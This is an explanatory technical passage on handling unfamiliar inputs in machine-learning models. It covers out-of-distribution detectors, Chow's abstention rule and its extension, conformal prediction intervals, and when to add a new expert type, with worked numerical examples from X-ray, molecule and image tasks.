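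A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat unfamiliar inputs as familiar. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on networks that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 combinations of network, task and type of shift, all 15 had an AUROC of around 50%, which is no better than guessing. A probe trained on labelled examples could separate familiar from unfamiliar materials in some cases but not in others. Where it could, the features contained a signal that the detectors missed.

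Detectors based on distance or density tended to do better the more the network's errors on unfamiliar materials exceeded its errors on familiar ones. This is encouraging, because detection matters more when that gap is large. A new material that the network represents much like familiar ones may also be one that it predicts well.

If a detector carries no information, the correct weight for every input is the type prior. Suppose an expert is right on 99% of familiar inputs and half of unfamiliar ones, and 3% of inputs are unfamiliar but look ordinary. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%. Setting $w_0$ to 0.03 everywhere lowers the stated probability from 99% to 97.5%, which matches that accuracy. The model is then calibrated on average, but its probabilities still can't be used to identify unsafe predictions.

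### Predict, abstain or widen the answer

A deployed system can ask a person instead of acting on the fallback prediction, or it can return a set of possible answers large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability.

The fallback prediction is most useful when the next decision depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the earlier X-ray example, the fallback raised the probability of a tumour on an unfamiliar image from 0.04 to 0.19. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the patient should have a scan whenever the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The fallback changes the decision from no scan to a scan. But nearly all of the 0.19 comes from the prior, so the quality of the decision depends on how accurate the designer's assumption about base rates is.

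#### Chow's rule

When a person is available, Chow's rule minimizes the expected loss. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and referring a case to a person has a loss of $c$, the system should refer the case whenever its chance of error exceeds $c$. The top diagnosis had a probability of 0.84 for the familiar X-ray and 0.51 for the unfamiliar one, so the chances of error are 0.16 and 0.49. With $c = 0.2$, the system answers the first and refers the second. With $c = 0.6$, it should answer both.

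Chow's rule, which refers an input when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, can fail badly for new classes if it is applied to an ordinary classifier. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) traces the failure to the classifier dividing all its probability among the known classes. Suppose a photograph has a 90% chance of showing a new animal, 9% of showing a cat and 1% of showing a dog. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs reports 90% for "cat", which is correct if the animal is one of the two. A blurred photograph that certainly shows a cat or a dog might get 50% for each. A threshold between 50% and 90% would refer the photograph of the familiar animal and accept the one that probably shows a new animal.

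The best rule adds a term for unfamiliarity. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the system should abstain when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,\bigl(1-\max_y p(y \mid x)\bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{q_0(x)}{q_1(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

Here $q_1$ is the density of familiar inputs, $c_{\text{in}}$ reflects the penalty for refusing a familiar input, and $c_{\text{out}}$ reflects the penalty for answering an unfamiliar one. Both constants depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs. If both are 0.05, the system refuses an input whose prediction has 95% confidence once $q_0$ exceeds 10% of $q_1$. If the confidence is 99%, $q_0$ has to exceed 82% of $q_1$.

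The comparison is simpler in a mixture with type 0. If the correct answer for an unfamiliar input is on the list, as it is for an X-ray from a new scanner, the system can apply Chow's rule directly to the combined prediction. If unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, every available answer is wrong for them, so the overall chance of error is $w_0 + (1-w_0)(1-\max_y p_e(y \mid x))$. With $w_0 = 0.3$ and an expert confidence of 0.9, the chance of error is 0.37.

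A referral policy also requires enough staff to review the referred cases. If staff can review 5% of cases and a new scanner suddenly supplies 20%, the fallback prediction is one option for the cases they can't review.

#### Prediction sets and what their coverage requires

A model with type 0 automatically widens its prediction sets for unfamiliar inputs. To reach 90% probability, the set for the familiar X-ray needs two diagnoses, "healthy" and "pneumonia", while the set for the unfamiliar one needs all three. These sets contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time only if the probabilities are right.

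Conformal prediction replaces that requirement with a test on held-out data. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* applies it to a mixture of four experts that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The method, TESSERA, first computes a difficulty score $S(x)$ for each input, either from the disagreement between the experts' means or from the noise that they predict. On a calibration set, it divides each error by this score and finds the value $\hat q$ that about 90% of the ratios stay below. The interval for a new input is

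$$\hat\mu(x) \pm \hat q\,S(x)$$

where $\hat\mu(x)$ is the mixture's mean. If $\hat q$ is 2.5, an input with a difficulty of 0.8 gets an interval of ±2.

The 90% coverage guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration and test examples could swap places without changing their joint distribution. The test molecules had core structures that were missing from the training and calibration data, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply. TESSERA's intervals still contained 91% of the true values, compared with 40% to 48% for intervals taken directly from the experts' uncertainty.

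The conformal step contributed more to this coverage than the routing did. A standard conformal method that gives every input nearly the same interval width also covered 91%, with an average width of 3.97, compared with 4.03 and 4.76 for the two versions of TESSERA. The experts' signals mainly helped to rank predictions by likely error. On a measure of ranking quality where lower is better, TESSERA scored 0.64 using disagreement and 0.58 using predicted noise, while the standard method scored 0.80.

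Even when the data are exchangeable, the coverage guarantee applies only to the average over all inputs. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, a method can reach 90% coverage with prediction sets that include the correct answer for 95% of familiar inputs and 45% of unfamiliar ones. If the calibration set contains only familiar inputs, overall coverage can also fall below 90%. With 90% coverage on familiar inputs and 40% on unfamiliar ones, it would be 85%.

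### Turning unfamiliar inputs into a new type

A single unfamiliar input is no reason to change the model, but several similar ones might be. A Dirichlet process mixture can start grouping them as early as the second. In the earlier example with known clusters at 0 and 5, suppose the model puts an input at 10 in a new cluster. If the next input is at 10.5, the model assigns a probability of about 92% that it belongs to the same cluster. Fifty unfamiliar inputs with unrelated causes would not form a cluster this way, and the fallback remains the right prediction for them.

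PULSE also learns to recognise a new class from unlabelled data by training a network to separate the resampled training data from the deployment data. On each pass, it uses the estimated share of familiar inputs to drop the deployment examples that look most familiar. The network's output serves as the probability of the new class. PULSE correctly identified 88% of new-class images on CIFAR-10 and 64% on CIFAR-100, but it treats all new classes as one and doesn't predict anything else about them.

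A new expert needs labelled answers. It is safest to start with the fallback prior as its prediction and update it as labels arrive. The number of labels needed depends on how far the answers for the new type of input differ from the prior. As a rule of thumb, estimating the frequencies of $K$ classes from $n$ examples adds about $(K-1)/2n$ to the log loss, which is about $1/n$ for three classes.

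Suppose the fallback is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and the true frequencies for the new type are (0.20, 0.70, 0.10). The fallback's expected log loss is then 0.34 nats higher than that of the true frequencies, and the new expert can beat it with a handful of labelled cases. If the true frequencies are (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), the difference is only 0.0065 nats, and the new expert needs about 150 cases. An expert that also uses 512 features has about a thousand parameters to fit, so by the same rule it would need roughly 1,500 cases to beat the fallback in the first example, unless regularisation or a shared head reduced the number. It could later improve on the plain frequencies if the features were informative.

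A new type is also worth adding only if inputs of that type will keep arriving. If a faulty camera produced a hundred strange images in one afternoon, the hospital should repair the camera rather than add a type for those images.

Adding a type changes the share of inputs that remain unfamiliar. If 6% of inputs were unfamiliar and the new type accounts for five of those six percentage points, $\pi_0$ should fall to 1%. If it stayed at 6%, an input ten times more likely under type 0 than under the other types would get a fallback weight of 39% instead of 9%.
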